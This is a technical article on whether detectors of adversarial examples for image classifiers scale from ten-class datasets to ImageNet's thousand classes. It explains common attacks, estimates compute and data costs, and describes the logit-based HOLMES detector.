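# Detecting adversarial examples for image classifiers with a thousand classes

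## Adversarial examples, detectors and the three datasets

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an image that has been slightly and deliberately changed so that the classifier mislabels it, though a person would notice little or no difference. A detector is an additional test or model for identifying adversarial images. Researchers turned to detectors because they had mostly failed to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, as Carlini and Wagner (2017) recount in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. A working detector would be useful even if the classifier still mislabeled these images. For instance, it could switch off the automatic system in a partly self-driving car and ask the driver to take over, as Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) suggest in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*.

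Developers built and tested many detectors on datasets with ten classes. Some researchers believe these methods do not carry over to ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### From image to label

Let K be the number of classes. The last layer of the classifier's neural network produces K raw scores, z_1 to z_K, one per class, and these scores are the logits. A function named softmax then turns them into probabilities:

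p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

If three classes have logits 4, 2 and 1, the exponentials of the logits are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier returns the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit.

Softmax discards some of the information in the logits. Logits of 14, 12 and 11 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, because adding 10 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor. Once one logit is far ahead of the others, its probability rounds to 100% whether it leads by 20 or by 40. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) bases a detector on this masking effect. An attack may keep raising the wrong class's logit long after its probability has reached 100%, which shows only in the logits. For similar reasons,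 several detectors take the logits as input, and one proposal for ImageNet keeps only the k largest (top-k) logits.

### How attackers make adversarial examples

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the usual formal definition. Let x be a clean image, meaning one that nobody has altered to mislead the classifier. An adversarial example is an image x' that lies close to x and receives a wrong label. "Close" needs a measure, and three are common:

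- L0 counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance: square every difference, add the squares and take the root.
- L-infinity is the largest single difference.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing four pixels of a grey image by 0.5 each gives an L0 of 4, an L2 of 1 and an L-infinity of 0.5. Changing all 784 pixels of a small grey image by 0.01 each gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 0.28 and an L-infinity of 0.01. None of these measures matches human perception exactly, and an attack usually keeps only one of them small.

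Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a simple linear model to explain why such small changes can be enough. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input numbers and the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every input by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε × m × n. This total grows with the size of the image even though each change stays the same size. With ε and m both at 0.01, the score rises by 0.08 for an image of 784 numbers and by 27 for one of 268,203. This suggests that large images are easier to attack, but Tanay and Griffin disputed that in a reply cited by Metzen and colleagues. They pointed out that the score of the clean image also grows with n, so the attacker's relative gain need not grow.

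A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 wrong labels to choose from, compared with nine for a classifier with ten classes. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner measured how much the choice of label affects the size of the change to the image. On handwritten digits the average L2 change was 1.36 for the easiest wrong label and 2.60 for the hardest, a ratio of about two. On ImageNet, where they sampled 100 target labels to save time, the figures were 0.32 and 2.22, a ratio of about seven. The comparison is loose because the two classifiers differ in many ways besides the number of classes. Still, a detection result on ImageNet is hard to interpret without knowing how the attacker picked the targets.

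Four attacks recur in the literature on detectors.

**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, changes an image in a single step. It computes the gradient of the classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) with respect to the image, then shifts every input number by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, with a rather large ε of 0.25, it raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

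**PGD** (projected gradient descent) repeats that step many times at a smaller size, bringing the image back within the permitted range of change after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from many random points in that range and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

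**The Carlini-Wagner attack** (CW) searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier predict a chosen target class. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times a penalty based on the gap between the target's logit and the largest other logit. The attack tries many values of c and runs a long gradient descent for each, so it is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks. Another setting, κ, sets the margin by which the target's logit should exceed the others, and a larger κ produces adversarial examples of higher confidence.

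**JSMA**, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes few pixels but may change them a lot. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) computed how strongly each pixel influences each output and first altered the pixels most useful for reaching a chosen label. On handwritten digits, the attack reached that label 97% of the time and altered 4% of the pixels on average.

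### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. In this literature, "ImageNet" means the 1,000-class subset used in an annual recognition contest. The organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and chose the classes so that none contains another (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The full ImageNet collection had about 14 million images in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

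| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Image format | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 28 × 28, grey | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1.2 million | 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 |

ImageNet photographs vary in size. Many of the experiments use Inception v3, a classifier that takes 299 × 299 pixel images with three colour values per pixel. Besides its training images, ImageNet has 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). Some researchers instead use Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version with 200 classes.

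Moving from MNIST to ImageNet therefore increases the number of classes by a factor of 100, the number of training images by 20 and the input size by 342, while the training images per class fall from 6,000 to about 1,200. The content of the images also differs. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) points to the variation within each ImageNet class, where the object may be small, cut off or half hidden. Some classes also look very similar to one another, unlike trucks and airplanes.

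### Detectors and their measures

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) divides detectors by their training data. A supervised detector is trained on adversarial examples as well as clean images. In a typical case, Metzen and colleagues trained a classifier as usual, then made one adversarial example from every training image. They then froze the classifier and trained a small side network, attached to one of its inner layers, to distinguish the adversarial examples from the clean images. An unsupervised detector is trained on clean images only. MagNet, for instance, passes an image through an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean images, and flags the image if the copy differs too much from the original.

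Supervised detectors need adversarial examples to train on, and they may miss attacks unlike those examples. Metzen and colleagues found that their detector generalised to similar and weaker attacks. Unsupervised detectors avoid both problems, but they have to learn what is normal from clean images alone, and clean ImageNet images vary widely.

Detectors of either kind can be class-conditional, meaning they keep a separate model, statistic or threshold for each class or pair of classes. For example, *HOLMES* (Wen, 2024) trained ten small detectors for a ten-class dataset and used the classifier's predicted label to choose which one to apply to the image.

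Two rates describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it flags, and Aldahdooh and colleagues count only those examples that actually fool the classifier. The false alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Most detectors give each image a score and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises the detection rate but also causes more false alarms. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the detector in one number. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean image (ties count half), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is convenient for comparing detectors but gives weight to thresholds that no operator would use, including those at which the detector flags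 half of all clean images.

All of these figures depend on what the attacker knows. An unaware attacker knows the classifier but not that a detector is present. An informed attacker also knows the detector and adjusts the attack to get past it. Carlini and Wagner call these zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers, and place between them an attacker who knows the type of detector but has no access to the trained detector. Wen calls the two kinds of attack standard and adaptive. The unaware attacker is the easiest test, and any serious detector should pass it.

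### What "does not scale" can mean

When a detector is said not to scale to ImageNet, the reason is often the amount of data or computation it would need. Wen says this of the logit-based detector in an earlier system, DCN, whose developers had left out ImageNet because, with so many classes, it was "unrealistic to get enough adversarial samples for training". Wen also considered it inefficient to build a separate detector for each of the 1,008 outputs of Inception v3 (1,000 classes and eight spare outputs). Both objections are about the number of classes. Wen's objection to MagNet is about the size of the training set, whose 1.2 million photographs would take just as long to process if they fell into ten classes. Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet in 2016 because of the size of the images, not the number of classes. The attack examines pairs of input numbers, and an image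 of 268,203 numbers has so many pairs that each step would take about 2^36 operations.

A detector that is practical to build for ImageNet may still be less accurate there at separating adversarial examples from clean images. Accuracy can drop even between datasets with the same number of classes. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt two supervised detectors and tested them against an attacker who used the CW attack and did not know about the detectors. On MNIST, the detectors caught 98% or more of the adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a detection rate of 70% came with a false alarm rate of 40%. Both datasets have ten classes, so the drop must come from the colour photographs, the larger input or the classifier, which was right 99.4% of the time on MNIST and 91.5% on CIFAR-10.

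A detector can have a good AUC and still raise too many **false alarms** to be useful. Suppose a service receives 10,000 clean images and ten adversarial ones a day. A detector that catches 99% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag about 510 images a day, 500 of them clean. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged images. It might be fine for a photo archive that checks them again, but hardly for a car that brakes at every alarm.

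The number of classes could cause any of these failures, but so could other differences between ImageNet and the small datasets. Larger images give an attacker more pixel values to change, although the detector in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* reportedly works better as resolution rises. More varied photographs make it harder to define a normal input. A less accurate classifier is probably also less confident on clean images, and a detector that uses logits may wrongly flag those images as adversarial. Accuracy does not depend only on the number of classes. Wen's classifiers correctly labelled 99.42% of test images on MNIST, 77.96% on CIFAR-10 and 78.8% on ImageNet, so accuracy was slightly lower on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes.

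To isolate the effect of the number of classes, an experimenter would have to vary it and hold everything else fixed, or hold it fixed and vary the rest. Metzen and colleagues came close to the second approach when they tested their detector on ten classes from ImageNet, keeping the large photographs but removing the other 990 classes. Most published tests change everything together, so it is unclear which of the reported problems with computation, accuracy and false alarms are due to the number of classes, and which would also arise with ten classes, given larger images, more varied data or a less accurate classifier.

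## How the cost of a detector grows with the number of classes

The most concrete objection to detection on ImageNet is that a supervised detector may need training examples for every pair of true and target classes. The true class of an adversarial example is the one a person would see in the image, and the target class is the one the classifier reports. With K classes there are K × (K − 1) ordered pairs, which is 90 for ten classes, 39,800 for the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet and 999,000 for a thousand. If so, going from ten classes to a thousand takes about 11,000 times as much data.

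### One adversarial example for every pair

Wen ran attacks on a desktop computer with one GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card and reports that the L0 and L-infinity versions of the CW attack took more than ten minutes for each ImageNet example. At exactly ten minutes, one example per pair would take:

999,000 × 10 minutes = 9,990,000 minutes = 166,500 hours ≈ 6,940 days ≈ 19 years

At 10 minutes per example, making one example for each of the 90 pairs of classes in a ten-class dataset would take 15 hours. One example per pair is also a small training set. For MNIST, Wen made nine targeted examples from each of 1,000 clean digits, or about 100 per pair. The same number per pair for ImageNet would require about 100 million examples, which would take about 1,900 years to make.

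These figures give the total time on a single card. Attacks on different images are independent, so 100 cards would finish the 19-year job in about ten weeks. The ten-minute figure also comes from two slow versions of CW that Wen used only for testing. The training data came from FGSM and the L2 version of CW, and the paper gives no time for the L2 version. Wen limited the two slow versions to 100 clean images per dataset because they took too long to run on more. That limit applied to MNIST and CIFAR-10 as well, so the attacks were already inconvenient with ten classes. On ImageNet, the reported detection results cover only the L2 version.

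Both slow attacks run loops inside other loops. The L0 version runs the whole L2 attack, restores the pixels that contributed least to the wrong label to their original values, and repeats the attack on the remaining pixels. The L-infinity version penalises every change above a cap and lowers the cap step by step. It may have to repeat this several times, doubling the constant c until the attack succeeds. Each round takes many passes through the classifier, and the number of rounds depends on the image and on how hard the target class is to reach.

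The number of classes hardly affects the computation needed for one pass through the classifier. In ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, the last layer connects 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, which takes about 2 million of the network's roughly 4 billion multiplications per image. Cutting the classes from 1,000 to ten would save about 0.05% of the computation. The total depends mostly on the size of the image and the depth of the network.

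Some attacks become slower as classes are added. Aldahdooh and colleagues note that one way to make an untargeted example is to run a targeted attack toward each wrong label and keep the result that changes the image least. This takes nine attacks per image with ten classes and 999 with a thousand. At ten minutes per attack, a single ImageNet photograph would occupy the graphics card for about a week. Wen tried nine random wrong labels per ImageNet photograph instead of all 999.

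The computation required by DeepFool, an untargeted attack used in many detector tests, also grows with K. At each step, DeepFool approximates the classifier by a linear function, finds the nearest boundary with another class and moves the image just across it. Finding that boundary requires a separate gradient for each class, but an implementation can avoid computing most of them by considering only the few classes with the largest logits.

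### Whether a detector needs every pair

Researchers usually make training data without targeting particular pairs of classes. Metzen and colleagues made one untargeted example from each training image. On CIFAR-10 this produced 45,000 examples, an average of 500 per pair. On all of ImageNet it would produce 1.2 million, an average of 1.2 per pair. These would be spread unevenly, because an untargeted attack usually ends in a class that resembles the true one, so many pairs of unlike classes would have no examples.

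The number of class pairs matters only if adversarial examples from different pairs have little in common. Metzen and colleagues suggest that their detector may recognise images that have moved from the region of clean images towards a nearby class boundary. A thousand classes have far more boundaries than ten. If crossing each boundary left a different trace, a detector would have to learn each trace separately, and the number of pairs would be a fair measure of the data it needs.

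There is some evidence that the traces overlap. Metzen and colleagues cite earlier work on universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that each fool a classifier on a large share of ImageNet photographs. Because each pattern works on images of many classes, it cannot be specific to one pair. They also point out that many universal patterns exist, some with little in common, so an attacker might choose among them in ways a detector could not predict.

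The HOLMES experiment on ImageNet comes close to directly testing whether a detector needs training examples of every pair of classes, though it was designed for another purpose. Its training set held about 5,000 examples, so it can have covered at most 0.5% of the pairs. Wen picked target labels at random, so almost every pair in the test set was new to the detectors, and they still flagged most of the adversarial examples. At least the detectors that read the largest logits do not seem to need examples of every pair.

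Other supervised detectors have done worse with sparse data. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained two of them on 70% of the 10,000 test images of Tiny-ImageNet and their adversarial versions, which is less than one example for every five pairs of classes. Both detectors missed several attacks completely. The researchers attribute this to an unsuitable setting in one detector and to the difficulty of measuring distances in high-dimensional data in the other, but sparse coverage of the pairs could also explain it.

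How much the pairs matter probably depends on what the detector takes as input. NSS, one of the detectors in the same review, computes 18 statistics of the pixels and doesn't use the classifier's output, so it has no direct information about either class. By contrast, if a detector takes all 1,000 logits in a fixed order, an attack that turns a bee into a palace changes two particular entries in the list, and an attack that turns a cardigan into a modem changes two others. Keeping only the largest logits is one way to reduce this dependence on the pair.

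### How different designs grow

Besides adversarial training data, a detector may need separate parts for each class, and it may have to store or process the clean training images. The table gives one design for each kind of growth.

| Cost grows with | Example | With ten classes | On ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | one SVM that reads six numbers per image | 1 SVM | 1 SVM |
| K | a density model and a threshold for each class | 10 models | 1,000 models |
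| K squared | a threshold for each ordered pair of classes | 90 thresholds | 999,000 thresholds |
| training images | a search for the nearest stored training images | 50,000 to 60,000 stored images | 1.2 million stored images |

Some detectors stay the same size however many classes there are. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) represents an image both as the list of internal values that the classifier computes and as a copy in which a secret key decides how each pixel value is rounded to a nearby prime number. It finds the image's neighbours in each representation and measures how much the two neighbourhoods disagree. Three such measures at two scales give six numbers, which a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups, uses to decide whether the image is clean. The SVM is the same size for any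 number of classes. Feature squeezing, another constant-size method, simplifies the image, for example by smoothing it, and flags the image if the classifier's probabilities change too much. It needs only one threshold, which its operator can set with clean images.

I-defender, one of the unsupervised detectors that Aldahdooh and colleagues describe, models the classifier's inner values separately for each class, using a Gaussian mixture (a sum of several bell-shaped distributions). It flags an image if the predicted class's model gives the image's inner values a probability below that class's threshold. A computer can easily handle a thousand such models. For example, the Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from an image to the centre of each class, and for a layer with 512 values, the centres of 1,000 classes come to 512,000 numbers. The detector also needs a covariance matrix, which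 records how the values vary together, but all classes share one matrix of 262,144 numbers. Separate matrices would contain 262 million numbers in total, and each would need more than 512 images of its class before the detector could invert it. ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class, so sharing the matrix avoids a shortage of data.

A similar shortage of images affects the thresholds. Suppose an operator sets a threshold for each class to flag 5% of its clean images, using images that the classifier did not see in training. With the 1,000 test images per class in CIFAR-10, the resulting false alarm rate would typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points. With the 50 images per class in the ImageNet validation set, it would typically be off by about 3 points, so some classes would have a false alarm rate of 2% and others 8% by chance. A single threshold for all classes would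 avoid this problem but would ignore real differences between classes.

HOLMES runs only one of its per-class detectors on each image, so adding classes does not slow detection. But the detectors split the training set, which leaves fewer examples for each. About 10,000 examples gave each of the ten MNIST detectors roughly 1,000, whereas 5,000 examples split among the 1,008 outputs of Inception v3 would give each detector about five. Wen suggests building ten detectors for ImageNet, each covering 100 classes, which would raise this to about 500, but did not test this version.

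A detector based on log-odds, the differences between pairs of logits, can keep a threshold for every ordered pair of classes, so the number of thresholds grows roughly with the square of the number of classes. For a thousand classes, the 999,000 thresholds take up about 4 megabytes. The detector doesn't need an adversarial example for each pair, because it can learn the thresholds from clean images. One clean photograph of a bee gives the difference between the bee logit and each of the other 999 logits, so 1,200 such photographs give 1,200 values for every pair that begins with "bee". The quadratic growth would be a serious obstacle if each pair needed its own trained network and adversarial examples.

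**Growth with the number of training images.** A nearest-neighbour detector compares an image with stored training images and checks whether the closest ones belong to the predicted class. For ImageNet, it stores 1.2 million lists of inner values, which take up about 10 gigabytes at 2,048 values per list and four bytes per value. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a version that first compresses the lists with principal component analysis, which summarises many correlated values with fewer.

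The time a detector takes to check an image is separate from the resources needed to train it. On CIFAR-10, Kaul and colleagues measured 0.005 seconds per image for feature squeezing, 0.012 for MagNet, 0.120 for their own detector, the six-number SVM, and 0.141 for the Mahalanobis detector. Feature squeezing and the SVM are both constant in size, but the SVM takes 24 times as long. Kaul and colleagues say their detector is slow because it compares neighbourhoods, and they recommend it for uses where reliability matters more than speed.

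### Methods and classes that testers left out

Researchers have several times left out a detector or part of a dataset to save computation. We can use the reasons they give to check whether the number of classes was responsible.

To test whether detection works on larger photographs and with a different type of classifier, Metzen and colleagues drew ten ImageNet classes at random: palace, joystick, bee, dugong, cardigan, modem, confectionery, valley, Persian cat and stone wall. This left 10,000 training images, 2,848 validation images and 500 test images. They used VGG16, already trained on ImageNet, as the classifier and kept only the logits for the ten classes.

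They used ten classes partly to reduce the computation needed to make adversarial examples. They tested five attacks, three of them at three strengths each, which made 11 versions to run on every image. The full training set would have required about 13 million adversarial examples. But they saved computation by using fewer images, not fewer classes. Ten photographs from each of the 1,000 classes would also have made a training set of 10,000, and the attacks would have taken nearly the same amount of computation, apart from DeepFool in its full form.

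Metzen and colleagues' other reason was that ImageNet contains groups of very similar classes, which they thought would make the attacker's task too easy. With only one cat among the ten classes, for instance, an attack could not succeed by getting a Persian cat classified as another breed. Similar classes probably also make detection harder, since a smaller change to the image is enough to switch the classifier's answer from one to the other, and in the same paper stronger versions of an attack were generally easier to detect.

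Metzen and colleagues tested their detector on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images from the ten classes, so guessing would score 50%. The detector was at least 85% accurate against every attack except the weakest setting of an iterative attack under the L2 measure, where it stayed at chance. A detector trained on the strongest setting of the same attack identified the weakest one with 78% accuracy, so the weak examples were detectable and training on them had failed to find the solution. On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's own accuracy below 30%. The ten-class results show that the detector can work on large photographs when the attacker is unaware of it, but not how well it would work with a thousand classes.

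Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers, also with ten classes), but only seven on Tiny-ImageNet. They left out deep neural rejection (DNR) because training its SVMs would have taken too much computation. DNR trains three SVMs to recognise the classes from different layers of the classifier and a fourth to combine their outputs. It flags an image if the highest class probability from the fourth SVM is too low. All four SVMs learn from clean images only, so the computation needed to generate adversarial examples was not a reason for the omission.

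The number of classes may have contributed, depending on how the SVMs handled 200 of them. An ordinary SVM separates two groups. One common extension trains an SVM for every unordered pair of classes, which means 45 for ten classes and 19,900 for 200. That looks prohibitive, but each of these SVMs sees only the images of two classes. Suppose there are N images in total and the training time of one SVM grows with the square of the images it receives. The total is then about:

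K² / 2 × (2N / K)² = 2N²

The number of classes, K, cancels out, so moving from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 to the 100,000 of Tiny-ImageNet would quadruple the work. The other common extension trains one SVM per class to separate it from all the rest. Each SVM trains on all N images, so the total work is K × N², and the same move would multiply it by 80, with a factor of 4 from the images and 20 from the classes. Aldahdooh and colleagues do not specify which extension they used. They also changed the classifier, from a small network on CIFAR-10 to the much deeper DenseNet-201 on Tiny-ImageNet, and longer lists of inner values would slow down either kind of SVM.

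One of the seven detectors they did run used a separate density estimate for each class, so computing 200 of these estimates was evidently feasible.

Kaul and colleagues compared their detector with six others on CIFAR-10 but only five on ImageNet, where they left out Be Your Own Neighborhood (BY). BY makes several altered copies of an image and checks how well they agree with the original. In this comparison, it relies on a self-supervised model, which learns from images without using their labels. Kaul and colleagues trained such a model for CIFAR-10 but considered the equivalent for ImageNet "computationally prohibitive". Because this kind of training doesn't use class labels, the heavy computation came from the number and size of the images, not the number of classes.

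The five detectors that they did compare on ImageNet included MagNet, which Wen had considered difficult to apply there because of the 1.2 million training images. By 2026 it was possible to run MagNet on ImageNet, but it was not useful, since its AUC was between 0.43 and 0.68 across six attacks.

In two of the three cases, the reduction in computation came from processing fewer or smaller images. DNR is the only case where the number of classes could have added much computation, and whether it did depends on a detail of the SVMs.

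### Faster attacks and what they miss

Ten minutes per example is a poor guide to what training data has to cost. A rough estimate for PGD with ten steps shows how much cheaper a fast attack can be. It rests on these assumptions:

- The classifier is ResNet-50, and one pass over an image takes 4 billion multiplications and as many additions, or 8 billion operations.
- Computing the gradient brings the cost of one PGD step to three times that of a single pass, or 24 billion operations.
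- A current data-centre graphics card sustains 50 trillion operations per second on this work when it processes many images together.

Ten steps then take 240 billion operations, or about 0.005 seconds per example. One example for each of the 1.2 million training images takes about 96 minutes on one card. If the card ran at only a tenth of the assumed speed, the job would take 16 hours.

The same calculation applies to the pairs, because PGD can also aim at a chosen label. One attempt for each of the 999,000 pairs would take about 80 minutes instead of 19 years, and 100 attempts per pair would take five and a half days. Some attempts would fail because ten small steps cannot reach every target, and attempts between very different classes would probably fail most often.

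Newer hardware explains only a small part of the difference. If a GTX 1080 sustains 3 trillion operations per second, it can generate a ten-step PGD example in 0.08 seconds and process the whole training set in a little over a day. Compared with Wen's ten minutes per example, changing the attack makes generation about 7,500 times faster, and changing the card makes it about 17 times faster again. The comparison is loose because Wen attacked a different classifier, Inception v3, but the attack clearly matters far more than the card.

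A defender who expects informed attackers has to generate adversarial examples repeatedly during training. Metzen and colleagues trained such a detector on CIFAR-10, making new adversarial examples for each small batch and altering each image with a probability of one half. Their attack targeted the detector in its current state, so examples from earlier in training would have been out of date. On ImageNet, under the assumptions above, 20 passes through the training images would add about 16 hours of PGD, plus the time needed to run the detector inside the attack.

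Fast attacks make it feasible to produce enough adversarial examples for 1,000 classes, but it is less certain that a detector trained on those examples will recognise slower attacks. Metzen and colleagues tested this on their ten ImageNet classes by training a detector on one attack and testing it on the others. The table shows detection accuracies, where 0.50 is chance. The iterative attack in the table repeats the FGSM step ten times and differs from PGD mainly in starting from the clean image instead of a random point nearby.

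| Attack in the test | Trained on FGSM | Trained on iterative L-infinity | Trained on DeepFool L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Iterative, L-infinity | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Iterative, L2 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| DeepFool, L2 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

A detector trained on FGSM, the attack that needs the least compute, had an accuracy of 0.89 on FGSM itself but only 0.61 on the L2 version of DeepFool. Using ten steps instead of one raised the accuracy on DeepFool only to 0.66. The detector trained on the L-infinity version of DeepFool scored at least 0.81 on every attack. In this experiment, the most useful training data came from an attack whose full version needs a gradient for every class. If DeepFool takes three steps per image and computes 1,000 gradients at each step, running it on all of ImageNet would take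 about 13 days on the card assumed above. Considering only the ten largest logits would reduce this to a few hours.

DeepFool's advantage did not hold on CIFAR-10, where detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly to other attacks, while those trained on the iterative attacks transferred fairly well to DeepFool. The best attack for training may vary with the dataset and the classifier, so a defender cannot simply choose the strongest one.

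The NSS detector is another reason for caution, because Aldahdooh and colleagues trained it only on PGD, a fast attack, and it transferred poorly to slower ones. On Tiny-ImageNet it detected 84% of the stronger L-infinity PGD examples but only 27% of the DeepFool examples, with a false alarm rate of about 22%. The gap was wider on MNIST, which has only ten classes. There it detected all of the L-infinity PGD examples but only 2% of those from the L-infinity version of CW.

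Some detectors lose much less on unseen attacks. Kaul and colleagues trained theirs on FGSM and PGD examples from CIFAR-10 and tested it on four other attacks. On CW, it classified 97.5% of images correctly, compared with 71% for the Mahalanobis detector and 60% for MagNet. On each of the other three attacks, it classified at least 93.5% correctly. Its six measures of disagreement between neighbourhoods may depend less on the particular attack than pixel statistics do, though this test covered only ten classes.

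A defender can also combine examples that are fast to generate with ones that are slow, as Wen did with FGSM and the L2 version of CW. Even at ten minutes each, 5,000 slow examples would take 35 days on one GTX 1080, or a little over four days on eight of them.

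## Training a detector on the largest logits

Wen used only 5,000 training examples for ImageNet, which is very few for a classifier with 1,000 classes, so each HOLMES detector was trained on just the 20 to 60 largest logits of an image. The method is based on an earlier detector that uses all of the logits.

### A small network that reads every logit

*DCN* (Wen, Hui and colleagues, 2018) combines a detector with a corrector. The detector is a shallow neural network that uses the K logits of an image to classify it as clean or adversarial. If it classifies the image as adversarial, the corrector searches the area around the image for the right label, as Wen (2022) explains in the doctoral thesis *Defending against adversarial machine learning attacks for deep neural networks*.

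HOLMES uses the same kind of detector, with three fully connected layers. Each unit in such a layer computes a weighted sum of all the numbers it receives and passes the result on, replacing negative values with zero. The last unit gives a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as adversarial. Training takes four steps:

1. Pick clean images that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Attack them and keep the adversarial examples that fool the classifier.
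3. Run the clean images and the adversarial examples through the classifier and record their logits.
4. Train the detector to output 0 for the logits of clean images and 1 for those of adversarial examples.

The detector never receives any pixels and the classifier is unchanged, so Wen presents HOLMES as an add-on that would work even with a classifier behind an online service. If the service returns only probabilities, however, an operator can work out the differences between the logits but not their actual values, which the detector relies on heavily.

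### Why the winning logit tends to be low

At the CW attack's default setting, κ = 0, the penalty for the target's logit trailing the largest other logit falls to zero once the target's logit is the largest. Raising it further does not reduce the penalty and may require a larger change to the image, so the attack tends to end with the target's logit only slightly above the next largest.

Wen illustrates this with a handwritten 3 that the attack turns into a 9. The logit for 3 starts at 53.28 and the logit for 9 at 15.42, so the attack has to close a gap of 37.86. It lowers the first and raises the second until they cross, while the other eight logits matter little. If both moved at the same rate, they would meet at about 34, well below the clean digit's largest logit.

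To check whether this is typical, Wen sampled 1,000 clean images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and made 1,000 successful adversarial examples with each of two attacks, targeted L2 CW and untargeted FGSM. The largest logit was between 10 and 70 for clean images and mostly below 10 for adversarial examples. The true class's logit must then also have dropped below 10, so these attacks seem to work more by lowering the true class's logit than by raising another class's.

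The logits of an adversarial example also varied less than those of a clean image. On MNIST, the variance of the ten logits was mostly under 100 for adversarial examples, with a concentration around 10, but was spread fairly evenly up to 400 for clean digits. This largely follows from the lower maximum. For example, the variance is 225 if one logit is 50 and the other nine are 0, but only 64 if two logits are 20 and the other eight are 0. Wen did not publish the same comparison for ImageNet, so the detector's design relied on the assumption that the pattern also holds for 1,000 classes.

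In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) independently found the same pattern on MNIST. They measured the largest logit of clean digits and of adversarial examples from three attacks. BIM in the table is the iterative version of FGSM.

| Images | Average largest logit | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.5 | ± 5.0 |
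| BIM | 10.8 | ± 5.2 |
| FGSM | 8.8 | ± 2.6 |
| DeepFool | 3.4 | ± 2.3 |

They suggest that an attack can lower the logits of the other classes more easily than it can raise the target's. The smallest logits were lower too, so the attacks seem to have lowered the whole list. The clean average of 16.5 is far below many of the values Wen found for clean digits. The scale of the logits evidently depends on the classifier, so a detector trained for one may not suit another.

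The largest logit alone would not make a good detector. If the clean and BIM values in the table follow normal distributions, such a detector would have an AUC of about 0.79 on BIM. Aigrain and Detyniecki's detector, a small network that reads all ten logits, reached 0.958. The logits below the largest therefore seem to contain much useful information, and a top-k detector keeps some of them.

The pattern depends on the attack stopping early. PGD usually runs for a fixed number of steps and can keep altering the image after the label has changed. In *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2019) ran ten steps of PGD on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that the average of the 1,000 logits usually went up. Aigrain and Detyniecki had found that it went down on MNIST. The maximum can still fall when the average rises, but a detector cannot rely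 on attacks lowering the logits in general. The pattern also may not hold for attacks that keep raising the wrong class's logit, like those in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, and an attacker who knows about the detector can do this on purpose.

### Two ways to vary the detectors

Wen finished HOLMES at the University of Hong Kong in 2020 and posted the paper in 2024. HOLMES replaces DCN's single detector with several, because Wen expects an attacker to find it harder to get past all of them. The detectors have the same design and differ only in their training data, which Wen varies in two ways.

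Wen groups the training examples by the label that the classifier gives them and trains a separate detector on each group. The detector for "9" learns to distinguish clean nines from other digits that an attack has made the classifier label as "9". Each detector has a simpler task but fewer training examples, and Wen considered the method too inefficient for ImageNet.

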